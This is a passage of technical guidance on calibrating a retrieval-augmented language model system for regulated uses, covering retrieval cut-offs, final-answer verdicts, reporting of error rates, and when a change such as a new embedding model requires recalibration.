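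Regulated uses need both guarantees, because an auditor will ask whether the system had the evidence and whether the answer was right. The developer should calibrate retrieval first, fix its cut-off, and then calibrate the final output on different questions. The stricter guarantee, which holds for a single calibration set, suits both stages because a regulator will judge the cut-offs in use. The developer should report the two rates side by side in the documentation, since adding them is valid only for a design like *TRAQ*'s. That design can make sense where an expert reviews a short list of possible answers and hundreds of model calls per question are acceptable.

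The developer of a regulated system should also agree in advance which changes require new calibration. A new embedding model, for example, requires new verdicts on the final answers as well as a new retrieval cut-off, because it changes what the language model reads. If there is money for only one set of labels, and a wrong answer can cause harm before anyone reads the sources, the developer should spend it on verdicts on final answers.
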